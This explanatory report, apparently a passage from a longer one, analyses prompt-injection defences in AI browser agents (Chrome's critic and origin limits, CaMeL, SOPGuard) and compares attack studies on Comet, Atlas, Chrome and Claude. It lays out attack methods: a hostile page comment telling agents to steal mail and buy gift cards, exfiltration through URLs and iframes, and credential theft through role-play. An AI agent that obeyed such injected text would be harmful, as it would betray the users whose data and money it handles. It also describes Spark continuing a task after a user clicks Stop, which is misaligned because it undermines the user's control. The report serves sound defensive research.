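*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences, including the spotlighting used by Chrome's planner, on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for tool-using agents. The loss of usefulness was fairly modest. The DeepMind researchers did not claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions.

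Chrome's design differs from both on the most important point, because its planner reads the untrusted page.

| | Dual-model idea | CaMeL | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the planning model read untrusted content? | No | No | Yes |
| How the system tracks data | By name, without checking its source | By the source and permitted readers of each value | By the sites a task may use |
| Main barrier to a harmful action | The planning model never reads the attack | Fixed policies | A second model's judgement and limits on sites |

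Google kept a trusted model that attackers can't address directly, but has it review the plan rather than write it. Chrome also lacks CaMeL's labels on individual values. In Bob's case, Chrome's critic might see only that the agent is about to send him a document, as the user asked, and approve the wrong address.

Google has not explained this choice, but web browsing probably made it hard to avoid. CaMeL can plan the email in advance because it knows which tools it has, but a browser agent doesn't know which buttons a shop's page will contain, or whether an item is in stock, until it gets there. Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* quotes researchers who think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. Parker's stated aim of making attacks "difficult and costly", rather than impossible, fits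 that view.

Chrome's critic adds another layer of AI, so Willison's objection to defences that work only most of the time also applies to it. He liked CaMeL partly because it did not add such a layer. The critic's isolation from the page makes it better than an ordinary AI filter, but it does not provide the kind of guarantee that CaMeL's fixed policies aim to provide.

### Agent Origin Sets

Agent Origin Sets limit which sites the agent can use during a task. They extend Site Isolation, the Chrome feature that keeps different sites in separate processes. An agent that could use every site would undo much of that protection.

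Parker describes two lists of origins for each task, read-only and read-writable. The model can receive content from read-only origins, but the agent can't click or type there. On read-writable origins, the agent can also click and type. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, such as an advertisement, Chrome doesn't send that frame to the model. Data from the listed origins can go only to read-writable ones.

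The planner can propose adding a site, but a separate gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the task. Like the critic, this function does not receive untrusted page content. A variant of the critic also checks any new origin before the agent goes there, even when a page tries to redirect the agent. In the audit of Comet, Trail of Bits used such a redirect to reach Gmail. The user can also give the planner a page by sharing its tab.

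Chrome has a separate rule for web addresses, which can themselves carry data out:

```
https://attacker.example/?note=meeting+moved+to+Friday
```

Chrome allows an address composed by the model only if that address is already known and public. It would block an address containing the user's private note. Encoding the note first, as LayerX did to get past Comet's check, would not help, because Chrome doesn't need to recognise the private data. The Browser Company redesigned Dia's web tool on a similar principle.

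These limits are looser than the rule Trail of Bits proposed, which would stop an agent from sending any more requests once it had read content from two origins. Chrome's agent can use as many sites as the gating function marks as relevant, so it could take the conference dates from the user's mailbox and book the flight to Lisbon. But once the mailbox and the airline are both on the list, the origin sets treat the dates no differently from the rest of her mail.

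Parker also writes that Google first built a simpler version, which tracked only the read-writable list. A site the agent only needed to read would probably go on that list too. Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tightening them.

### The order of checks in Chrome's code

Part of this system is open to inspection. Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, publishes the code that decides whether the agent can move to another page. In the version of June 2026, the checks run in this order:

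1. If the user's employer has explicitly allowed or blocked the destination, Chrome follows that setting.
2. If the destination is on a fixed list of allowed or blocked sites, Chrome follows the list.
3. If the new page has the same origin as the current one, the agent can go there.
4. If the destination is on a list of sensitive sites and the user has not already approved it, Chrome asks her.
5. If the agent has already used the site, or Google's server has told it to, the agent can continue.
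6. If the site is new, Chrome can ask Google's server, ask the user, or let the agent through, depending on its settings.

A fooled agent would meet the limit on unrelated sites at the last step, where the code is less strict than the published design. Chromium's default settings turn on the question about sensitive sites but turn off the confirmation of new ones. With those defaults, this part of the browser would let the agent go to a new site that is on none of the lists.

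Users' copies of Chrome may work differently, because Google can change such settings remotely and its servers may vet the destination before they send an instruction to the browser. According to Google's instructions for auto browse, Gemini keeps to websites and actions relevant to the task. Outsiders can read the code for the gate, but it doesn't show whether Google has closed the gate for a particular user.

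The Chromium code also has a trial mode, which is consistent with Parker's remark about testing the restrictions. According to a comment in the code, Chrome can check with the server whether a new site is acceptable and only record the answer, so the agent goes ahead even if the answer is no. Google could use this mode to find out how many legitimate tasks the check would interrupt, but the check wouldn't protect users in the meantime.

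According to Chromium, the server's actions can add a site to the list of permitted destinations, and so can confirmation by a model or the user. Another setting, on by default, lets a request to use one of the agent's tools add a site implicitly. If Google doesn't check those requests before they reach the browser, a fooled planner could add a site just by requesting to go there. Sensitive sites are safer in this respect because Chrome keeps a separate record of the ones the user has confirmed.

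Chromium's listed reasons for refusing to act on a page include a numerical address instead of a site name, a domain that imitates a well-known one, and a warning from Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites. These rules could help against phishing sites like the fake Walmart site where Comet made a payment in an experiment, but not if the site had an original domain name and Safe Browsing had not yet detected it.

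### The injection classifier

Parker writes that Chrome also has a classifier that checks every page the agent sees for indirect prompt injection. The classifier runs at the same time as the planner, so it adds little delay, but the planner may already have read the malicious text by the time the classifier flags it. Chrome then blocks actions based on that text.

Google uses this classifier alongside Chrome's existing scans for ordinary scams. Like BrowseSafe, it can miss unfamiliar attacks, and Parker concedes that it can't flag everything that might influence the model. He gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms. Chrome depends on the classifier less than a browser with no other protection would, because the critic and the site limits can still work if it fails.

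### Confirmations and the work log

Chrome asks the user before its password manager signs in to a site and before the agent visits certain sites that deal with banking or personal medical information. The second check uses a fixed list, so a prompt injection can't make the agent skip it. It wouldn't cover a small clinic's site that is missing from the list, though other confirmations might still apply.

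Confirmations for purchases, messages and other consequential actions are less certain because Chrome relies partly on models to determine when they are needed. In August 2026, Google's *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) told business customers that Chrome requires explicit human approval before "any high-stakes action". Google's instructions for users say only that Gemini "aims to" ask. This weaker claim is more credible because the same instructions warn of unauthorised purchases.

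Besides messages and web forms, Google lists starting a task, changing the user's data and scheduling an event as reasons to ask for approval. Each request is reasonable, but someone who uses the agent every day could see so many that she stops reading them. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He later gave the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. An ordinary user who has already approved several requests that evening could make a similar mistake.

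The work log lists each of the agent's steps in the tab as it happens, and the user can pause the agent, take over or stop it. Berschadski adds that Chrome marks the agent's page visits in the browsing history, so users can check afterwards where it went. The log helps users spot a task that is slowly going wrong, but is less useful against a single bad click, which may take effect before anyone reads the entry.

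Google nevertheless calls user monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and tells users they are responsible for what Gemini does, including mistaken purchases. This reliance on users is hard to reconcile with a design that assumes the agent will be fooled and tries to contain the damage automatically. It also puts much the same burden on them as Atlas's watch mode did.

Employers get some controls that individual users don't. Berschadski writes that Chrome Enterprise Premium, a paid version for organisations, inspects the data the agent handles and can block transfers of confidential material. The agent also can't open or export company data that the employee has no right to, although this doesn't stop an injection from misusing the permissions she has.

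### A grocery order with a hostile comment

This example shows where each of the overlapping defences matters. A user has a lasagne recipe open and asks Gemini to order the ingredients from her usual supermarket, where she is signed in. An attacker has left a comment on the recipe page instructing AI agents to collect the reader's recent emails, post her home address under the recipe and add two gift cards to her basket.

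Gemini shows her a plan, and she starts the task. The gating function admits the recipe site and the supermarket because both are relevant. When the agent reads the recipe, the classifier may flag the comment and block any action based on it. If the classifier misses the comment, spotlighting and training may still keep the planner working on the shopping list. The table covers the case where all of these defences have failed and the planner follows the attacker's instructions.

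| What the fooled agent tries | Defence that should stop it | Fixed rule or judgement | Next defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the user's mailbox | Limits on sites, because groceries don't require her mail | A model judges relevance and the browser enforces the result | The critic |
| Send her details to the attacker inside a web address | The check for known, public addresses | Fixed rule | Limits on sites |
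| Post her home address under the recipe | A read-only listing for the recipe site, if Google has added that list | A model chooses the list and the browser enforces it | The critic, then a confirmation |
| Add gift cards to the basket | The critic | Judgement | The user's review before payment |
| Change the delivery address in her supermarket account | The critic | Judgement | A confirmation before changing her data |
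| Pay for the order | Handing the payment back to the user | Mostly judgement | The user's attention to the work log |

The most dependable defences are the fixed rules: the check on web addresses, the lists of blocked and sensitive sites, the permission for the password manager and an employer's own restrictions. An attacker's wording doesn't affect these rules, though their lists can have gaps. The critic, the classifier and most of the confirmations depend on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. The origin sets combine the two approaches, because a model decides what belongs on a list that the browser can then enforce reliably.

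Site limits don't block the gift cards, because the agent needs to act on the supermarket's site to do the shopping. The critic should flag them, since they aren't ingredients. A more careful attacker could ask for six packets of an expensive cheese instead. Cheese belongs in lasagne, and the critic doesn't receive the recipe's text, so it may approve the order. The user might notice the quantity when she reviews the basket, or she might pay without looking.

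Which sites the agent can use also depends on the request. If the recipe had been in an email, the gating function would have had to allow the mailbox because it was relevant. An injection in another message could then tell the agent to copy her mail into the supermarket's site, for example into the box for delivery notes. The critic and the confirmations would have to prevent this. The Instagram attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated poses the same problem.

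### Gemini Spark's access to Chrome

On 30 July 2026, Google connected auto browse to Gemini Spark, an agent that runs in the cloud. Digital Trends reports that Google launched Spark in May and that Spark can keep working after the user closes her laptop. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) announced in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that, with her permission, Spark can now use her saved passwords and the accounts she is signed in to in Chrome. The feature came first to the United States.

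The link brings more private data and more untrusted text into the same task. Spark can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, earlier chats, the user's location and websites where they are signed in. It can also share the user's contact details, files and other sensitive information with sites. An attacker who manipulates Spark could therefore reach more private data than one who manipulates auto browse during a single shopping trip.

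Letting Spark direct Chrome could also weaken the critic, which compares each action with the user's goal. When the user types a request into Chrome, the goal comes directly from them, but Spark may read their email before deciding what to do in the browser. If a malicious email has changed the task, the critic might approve harmful actions because they match the task it received. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines this general type of attack, in which an injection passes from one agent to another. Google has not explained whether Chrome's critic receives the user's original words or Spark's version of them.

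Google writes that Chrome asks for permission the first time Spark needs the browser on a device, and that Spark asks again before each task that involves browsing. This gives the user a chance to notice a task she didn't request. Coimbra and Dsilva also mention protection against prompt injection, without explaining how it works. Engadget reported in *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities* that it had asked Google what the integration meant in practice for users.

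Stopping Spark is also more complicated than stopping auto browse. If the user clicks "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, Spark stops using her browser but may try to finish the task another way, such as with a remote browser or a different tool. To cancel the task completely, she has to click a separate "Stop" in Spark's own text box. A user alarmed by something the agent has just done could easily click the first button and think she has ended the task.

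Spark can use a user's own Chrome, and the accounts signed in there, only while her computer is awake. If she turns it off, Spark may switch to the remote browser, where the task stops at any login page until she takes over. Spark can still reach her signed-in Chrome accounts if she leaves the computer running unattended, which cloud agents encourage.

### Google's tests and rewards

Like OpenAI, Google tests its own agent with an automated attack system. Parker explains that security researchers write a varied set of attacks, and language models then generate more based on these. The system puts the attacks on isolated test sites and measures how often they derail Chrome's agent. Google prioritises attacks that could reach many people through social media posts or advertisements, and those that could cause lasting harm, such as a payment or a stolen password. Engineers use the attack success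 rate to see whether a change to Chrome has made the agent more or less safe, and Chrome's automatic updates can deliver a fix quickly.

Google has not published that rate. Parker gave no figure in December 2025, and neither did Berschadski eight months later, when he described the same tests as a way to make the defences "ironclad". There are also no public results for the critic alone, such as how many harmful actions it vetoes or how often it stops legitimate ones. OpenAI had at least published scores for Operator and ChatGPT agent, though not for Atlas. Google explained its design in more detail than OpenAI did but gave users less evidence of how well it works. Outside studies, such as Roesner and Kohlbrenner's, can test the finished browser but can't easily measure each defence separately.

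Google extended Chrome's reward programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, to the agent and offered up to $20,000 for a serious breach of its security boundaries. Before that, Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* already offered more for some other Chrome flaws, including up to $30,000 for getting around Site Isolation and up to $250,000 for breaking out of the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer.

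The reward covers some attacks more clearly than others. If a researcher makes the agent open a mailbox unrelated to the task, the agent has clearly crossed a boundary. It is unclear whether an attack would qualify if it made the agent add six packets of expensive cheese to the basket on a permitted supermarket's site. The user could lose money, but the agent would not have crossed a boundary.

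## Whether the later browsers were safer

Google's published design and OpenAI's automated attacker suggest that the companies that came later built safer browsers. That conclusion depends on three claims:

- OpenAI and Google documented more defences at release than Perplexity and The Browser Company had.
- Atlas and Chrome resisted attacks better than Comet and Dia.
- They did better because they launched later and could learn from the early browsers' mistakes.

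It is mostly true that the later browsers documented their defences better. The available tests don't show that Atlas resisted prompt injection better than the earlier browsers, and they leave much of Chrome's design untested. Where the browsers do differ, the companies' experience and the powers they gave their agents explain the differences better than launch dates do.

### What the companies documented

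Both later entrants, Google and OpenAI, documented their products better at release than Perplexity did. Google published Chrome's design before it released auto browse, and OpenAI published the limits on Atlas's agent at launch, while Perplexity advertised Comet's security only in general terms.

A developer's size predicts how much safety information it publishes at least as well as launch order does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents, as of the end of 2025, and found nothing public in 135 of the 240 cases. For browser agents, 60% of the information was missing, compared with 44% for chat products. The most thorough reports came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Only four products had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model behind it, and neither Comet nor Atlas was among them. Chrome's auto browse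 came out too late to be included.

There are also exceptions among both the earlier and the later browsers. The Browser Company launched first, but it was publicly discussing prompt injection by the time it opened Dia to everyone. Perplexity released BrowseSafe and its test pages in December 2025, which outsiders could check. OpenAI published no attack success rate for Atlas, and Google published none for Chrome.

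Anthropic was more open about its agentic extension, Claude for Chrome. When the pilot began in August 2025, the company disclosed that attacks in its own tests had succeeded nearly a quarter of the time, according to aggregoctt's *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. It also gave security as the reason for starting with only 1,000 subscribers. The success rate gave early customers some indication of the risk, but it can't rank Claude against Comet or Atlas because such rates depend on the attacks and on which safeguards are running. It is also too old to describe the version that, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026), left beta a year later.

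Even a current rate would cover only prompt injection. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* describes a bug that let any other browser extension take over Claude's. A model that resisted every malicious web page would still have been exposed to this bug.

### Seven products on the same test pages

Roesner and Kohlbrenner made the fairest comparison of how the products behave, because they tried the same pages on all of them within a few weeks, in late January and early February 2026. They used the latest stable macOS versions of seven products: Comet, Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Brave with its assistant Leo, and Firefox's AI Mode. They tested Atlas with and without agent mode, and included auto browse, which Google released while they were working. They did not test Dia.

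The researchers built small websites on two domains. On one page, a person called Alice wrote that she liked cats, and other pages named other animals. Some pages contained an embedded frame, a page displayed inside another page, as many advertisements are. The researchers asked each agent to summarise a page or answer questions about it, and the answer showed which parts the agent had read. They also checked whether the agent would type into a page, obey instructions on it, read a password displayed as dots, or bring up one site's content while the user was on another.

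They recorded what each agent did, which may be less than it could do. A model sometimes refuses a step that the browser's software would allow, and a cleverer request might get past that refusal.

| Product | Reads frames from another origin | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks | Reads masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
| Atlas in agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in logged-in mode |
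| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, with auto browse | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Atlas without agent mode | No | Asks to switch to agent mode | Asks to switch to agent mode | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave with Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Comet, Atlas in agent mode, Chrome and Claude for Chrome therefore all let an agent cross the boundary that the same-origin policy sets between a page and a frame from another site. Comet was an early entrant, and Atlas and Chrome came later. In all four products, an attacker who got a prompt injection past the model could use the agent to read content that a script could not reach.

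The researchers observed less protection in Chrome than Google's published design described. Parker had written that Chrome would withhold a frame from the model if its origin was not on the task's lists. But Gemini read frames from another origin, and the researchers concluded that auto browse met the conditions for an attack. Google may have applied the restriction only to some tasks, or its gating function may have classified the frames as relevant. Google had also said that it was starting with a simpler version of the lists.

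They demonstrated one working data theft, against Atlas in agent mode. An embedded frame, such as an advertisement in a mailbox, contains instructions for the agent. When the user asks for a summary of the page, the agent includes the mail in its summary and then types the summary into a self-submitting form in the frame. A malicious page could also take content from a frame inside it. This is harder to exploit on real sites, because many sensitive sites can't be displayed in frames or don't keep the user signed in there.

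The success against Atlas is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers gave the agent some reason to comply. To test whether agents would obey a page, they typed "please do what the page instructs". Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Chrome refused, and one of those three replied that it could not follow instructions embedded in web content. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete prompt-injection attack. That objection is partly reasonable, but the other three agents refused the same request.

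The researchers weren't trying to find strong injections, so the refusals do not show that Comet or Chrome would withstand one. Still, only one test checked whether all three browsers would obey an injection, and in it Comet, the early entrant, resisted while ChatGPT Atlas did not. By then Comet had been on the market for more than six months and Perplexity had repaired it several times, so the result is little evidence of how well it resisted injections in July 2025.

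The experiments also showed a risk that doesn't require injection: several agents remember what they read on earlier sites. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list seven animals that Alice liked, drawn from pages on different sites. If one of those pages had been a fake bank site with a false phone number, Comet might later have given that number as the bank's. Atlas and Chrome also combined chat history across tabs.

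### Capability and risk

The clearest pattern in the table is that the more capable agents were also more exposed. Copilot, Leo and Firefox's assistant could not type into a page, so an injection could not use them to fill in an attacker's form. Firefox's assistant was the most restricted. Its model received only the text the browser sent when the user pressed a button, without any embedded frames. A University of Washington news release describes Firefox as the least risky and least capable product in the study.

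Of the four stronger agents, only Claude for Chrome could insert its own JavaScript into a page, including inside frames from other sites. A hijacked agent with that power could do almost anything the page could. On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against Claude for this reason, and they place Atlas, Comet and Chrome together on the riskier side.

They attribute Claude's extra power to its being an extension with access to every site. OpenAI has since moved its own agent into an extension. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI let the extension control Chrome tabs on all ChatGPT plans, and that the extension's store listing showed about 7 million users. OpenAI's extension may not have the same permissions as Claude's, but its agent still has access to users'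 signed-in accounts even though Atlas has closed.

Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research, and Microsoft's Edge came out among the safer products. The funding probably had little influence, since Edge's good result was mainly due to how little its assistant, Copilot, could do. Edge also did worse than most on one measure, because Copilot was the only assistant that freely read several tabs from different sites without asking the user.

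The companies' responses don't follow launch order either. Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings, while OpenAI declined them. Perplexity had not replied when the researchers wrote the paper, and the university later listed it among the companies that declined.

### How often private data crossed between sites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded whether a transfer between sites was possible. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how often an attacker's attempts to cause one succeeded.

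The researchers imitated ten kinds of site that hold private information, including banks, mailboxes and pharmacies, and five sites where an attacker could receive it: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the user first had the agent do a task with private data on a site from the first group. The user then gave it an ordinary task, such as replying to a post, on a site from the second group, where the attacker had left a request for the data. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted.

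They had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each of the 50 combinations three times. That makes 150 runs for each model. Adding up their results gives these rates:

| Browser and model | All runs | Google Forms | The other four kinds of site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 28 of 30 | 53% |
| Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 30 of 30 | 58% |
| Atlas with GPT-5.5 | 66% | 29 of 30 | 58% |

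Comet with a third model, GPT-5.4, had a similar rate. With 150 runs each, chance could easily produce a gap of five or six percentage points, so the figures give no reason to prefer either browser. Changing the model inside Comet made as much difference as switching from Comet to Atlas.

Agents leaked data most often on Google Forms, perhaps because an attacker can design the whole form and entering information is a normal part of using one. On the other sites, the attacker controlled only a post or comment, but the agents still leaked data more than half the time.

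These rates are far higher than the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured with injections from real pages. Wang and colleagues wrote their attacks to fit each page, and the user had just shown the agent the private data. They also used a model to refine the attacks on the study's three open-source agents, which usually raised the rate further. They tested Comet and Atlas with only the handwritten versions, so refined attacks might succeed against those browsers more often than the table suggests.

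The researchers did not test Dia or Chrome. Leaving out Chrome is a serious gap because Google designed its site limits to stop this kind of transfer. The Atlas results don't support the idea that later browsers resisted better, and the question remains open for Chrome.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether detectors could recognise the contaminated pages. The original BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of them, depending on the site, and wrongly flagged 7% to 39% of clean pages. Other detectors caught nearly every attack but raised many false alarms, and no detector did well on both measures. Perplexity's newer detectors came out after this test.

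### SOPGuard and its cost

Wang and colleagues built a defence called SOPGuard that doesn't need to recognise an attack. Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin. If the agent later writes a summary or calculates something from labelled text, the result inherits the labels. Before the agent types text *x* into a page, SOPGuard makes this comparison:

```
O(x) = O(d1) ∪ O(d2) ∪ … ∪ O(dn)
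ask the user if any origin in O(x) differs from the page's origin
```

Here d1 to dn are the pieces of text that the agent used to produce *x*, and O gives the set of origins attached to each.

In the Lisbon booking, the conference dates carry the label of the user's mail site. When the agent tries to type them into the airline's page, the origins differ, so the browser pauses and asks for her approval. She gives it, and the booking continues. If a hotel review had led the agent to paste her mail into a reply box, the same check would have interrupted it. Trail of Bits' proposed rule would have blocked both transfers, whereas SOPGuard lets her decide.

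SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero on the researchers' benchmark. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the researchers detected no loss of usefulness. SOPGuard also costs more to run, because the agent's own model has to work out which earlier texts a new one came from. The stronger models did this well, even with data from ten origins, but a smaller one made more mistakes. If the model leaves out a label, SOPGuard can miss a transfer.

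An attacker can also try to confuse the labelling. When the researchers refined attacks automatically, those aimed at the labelling succeeded slightly more often than ordinary ones but took many more attempts.

The count of zero violations also depends on the user, because transfers she approves are not counted. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people did not reliably notice security warnings or act on them. SOPGuard's request for approval is still better than a general warning, because it names the two sites and appears just before the data moves.

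The researchers built SOPGuard only into the open-source BrowserOS. Their work shows that a browser maker could add origin checks while slowing the browser only slightly, and the results for Comet and Atlas suggest that both needed similar checks.

### LayerX's phishing tests

Chrome did better than Atlas in a different kind of test. LayerX, which sells browser security, opened 103 real phishing pages in several browsers. Atlas stopped six of them, or 5.8%, while Chrome stopped 47% and Edge 53%, according to eSecurity Planet's *LayerX Exposes Critical Flaw in OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. In a separate LayerX test of 100 sites, Edge again did best, stopping 54%, while Comet stopped 7%, according to NHIMG's *AI browsers expose a new phishing control gap for enterprises*.

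These figures concern sites built to deceive people, and they mostly reflect how well each browser recognises known dangerous pages. They don't measure resistance to prompt injection. A hostile comment on Reddit would pass such a filter, because Reddit is a legitimate site. The pages were also chosen by a vendor that could use alarming results to sell its product. But the gap is too large to dismiss on those grounds alone, and it also matters for agents, which can enter card details on a fake shop's page.

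Atlas and Comet did almost equally badly, although Atlas launched 104 days after Comet. Chrome did far better. Google was late to give Chrome an agent that could take actions, but it had spent many years collecting reports of dangerous sites. LayerX found that most of the Chromium-based browsers in its second test used Google's phishing protection to some extent, so a new browser maker can use part of that work. Comet's result suggests that Perplexity used little of it or had not connected it properly.

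### Flaws that affected early and later products alike

Three sets of findings from 2026 cut across the launch order.

In June, LayerX reported that it could get six products, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension, to hand over login credentials by convincing the agent it was playing a game. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw, Perplexity closed LayerX's report without acting, and Anthropic made a patch that LayerX said failed.

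In August, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge using ordinary emails, invitations and links (Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*). Approval prompts did not always stop the attacks, but the research did not confirm that criminals were using them widely (PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*).

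In September, researchers at Forever Security published BragJack, a technique that lets a malicious extension send its own commands to the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* reports that Google and Microsoft fixed the flaws in Chrome and Edge before publication. The user must already have installed the extension, which makes the danger more limited than that of a malicious web page. Unit 42 separately reported the Chrome flaw as its own discovery and says Google fixed it in early January 2026, before auto browse was available.

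OpenAI and Google have somewhat better records on repairs than Perplexity in these cases. OpenAI fixed the flaw that LayerX reported, while Perplexity rejected the report, much as it had rejected LayerX's CometJacking report the year before. But Perplexity paid the BragJack researchers $7,000, the same as Google, so it did recognise that problem. The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reports that LayerX told the companies about the flaw it had found between October 2025 and January 2026. Atlas was therefore vulnerable to it too, whatever OpenAI had learned from Comet. Chrome was not among the six products LayerX tested.

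### What a 1% success rate would mean

A list of flaws doesn't tell a user how likely an attack is to succeed against her. Willison's objection to defences that work 99% of the time applies to other success rates too. If each encounter with an injection succeeded with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* encounters would be:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
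```

| Success rate per encounter | 10 encounters | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An ordinary user might never encounter 100 injections. At the frequency that Khodayari and colleagues found on public pages, an agent reading 100 random pages a day would take about 340 years to encounter that many. A user whose mailbox attracts attackers could reach 100 much sooner, because each email costs almost nothing to send.

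The calculation also assumes that the outcome of each injection is independent of the others, which is wrong in several ways. An agent that rejects one injection will probably reject an identical copy. If the same text always produced the same outcome, a 1% risk from one copy would still be 1% from 100 copies.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than repeated independent attempts would. In the adaptive tests by Chen and colleagues at Perplexity, the first attempt against an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 0.49% of tasks. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed at least once on about 27% of tasks, but the attacker, who revised after each failure, succeeded on 65%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the first-attempt rate of 2.05% would imply 73%, but the attacker reached only 31%, presumably because no revision worked on some tasks. A single published rate therefore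 can't show how a browser will hold up against a persistent attacker.

Attack outcomes are also correlated across copies of the same browser. If a million users each met one injection and the average success rate was 1%, the expected number of victims would be 10,000 with or without that correlation. But if all copies ran the same model and met the same text, most injections might affect nobody and an occasional one might affect nearly everyone. A fast update after the first reports is therefore valuable.

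### Whether launching later was the cause

Google and OpenAI may have learned something from the early browsers, but their main defences have other origins. Google credits research unrelated to Comet for the idea behind its critic, and OpenAI's confirmations and injection monitor date from Operator. Google did have more to learn from by January 2026, including Brave's reports about Comet, the first attacks on Atlas and a growing body of research.

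Any such advantage also fades quickly, because browsers keep changing after release. By February 2026, Perplexity could read the same research as Google and send improvements to its users. Entering late may also bring pressure to catch up. Roesner said in the university's news release that companies were pushing these browsers out "because they're under competitive pressure".

The browsers' records point to causes other than launch order. If launch order were the main cause, the two early browsers should resemble each other, and so should the two later ones. But Dia and Comet, released 28 days apart, had very different records. Atlas and Chrome also differed, at least on phishing and in the test of whether they obeyed a page.

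Company size and control of the model probably explain much of the difference in documentation. OpenAI and Google already had staff who wrote safety reports, and could train their own models on new attacks. Wang and colleagues ran Comet on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which Perplexity could retrain in the same way, so Perplexity had more reason to build a separate detector. However, Atlas was no more resistant than Comet in Wang and colleagues' tests, even though OpenAI is the larger company.

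Experience with browser security fits the evidence for Chrome better than launch order does. Google had built Site Isolation and Safe Browsing long before it let an agent act in Chrome, and much of its new design extends them. OpenAI had years of experience with models but was new to browsers, and Atlas's phishing result was close to Comet's. Microsoft also had long experience with browsers, and Edge had the best phishing result.

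Narrower powers explain Dia's record, and perhaps part of Chrome's. Dia wrote nothing on a page without approval. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reports that auto browse pauses before purchases and social media posts, two steps that an attacker would often need. Chrome is harder to compare because its agent can use signed-in accounts and read embedded frames. But the University of Washington results strongly support this explanation, because the products with the fewest powers were the safest, regardless of who made them or when.

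Google also offered auto browse only to paying subscribers in the United States at first. This reduced the number of possible victims and gave criminals less reason to design attacks for it, but did not make any particular attack less likely to work. A high price does not keep researchers away either, since Brave found its first flaw in Comet while Perplexity was still charging $200 a month.

Uneven attention from researchers probably distorts the public record more than anything else. Comet was the first of these browsers that could act in a logged-in session, so it was the obvious place to start for anyone studying prompt injection in the summer of 2025. Suppose two browsers were equally weak, and each team that examined one had a 50% chance of finding a flaw. Ten teams examining the first would find five flaws on average, and two teams examining the second would find one. The first browser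 would look much worse only because more teams had examined it.

By October 2025, the researchers had methods ready to use on the next product. Fortune (2025) reports that Brave published an account of attacks on AI browsers hours after Atlas launched. Comet's long list of early flaws therefore shows that Perplexity released a vulnerable browser, but not that Comet was more vulnerable than Atlas. A proper comparison would require running the same attacks on both launch versions, which nobody can do now that OpenAI has shut Atlas down.
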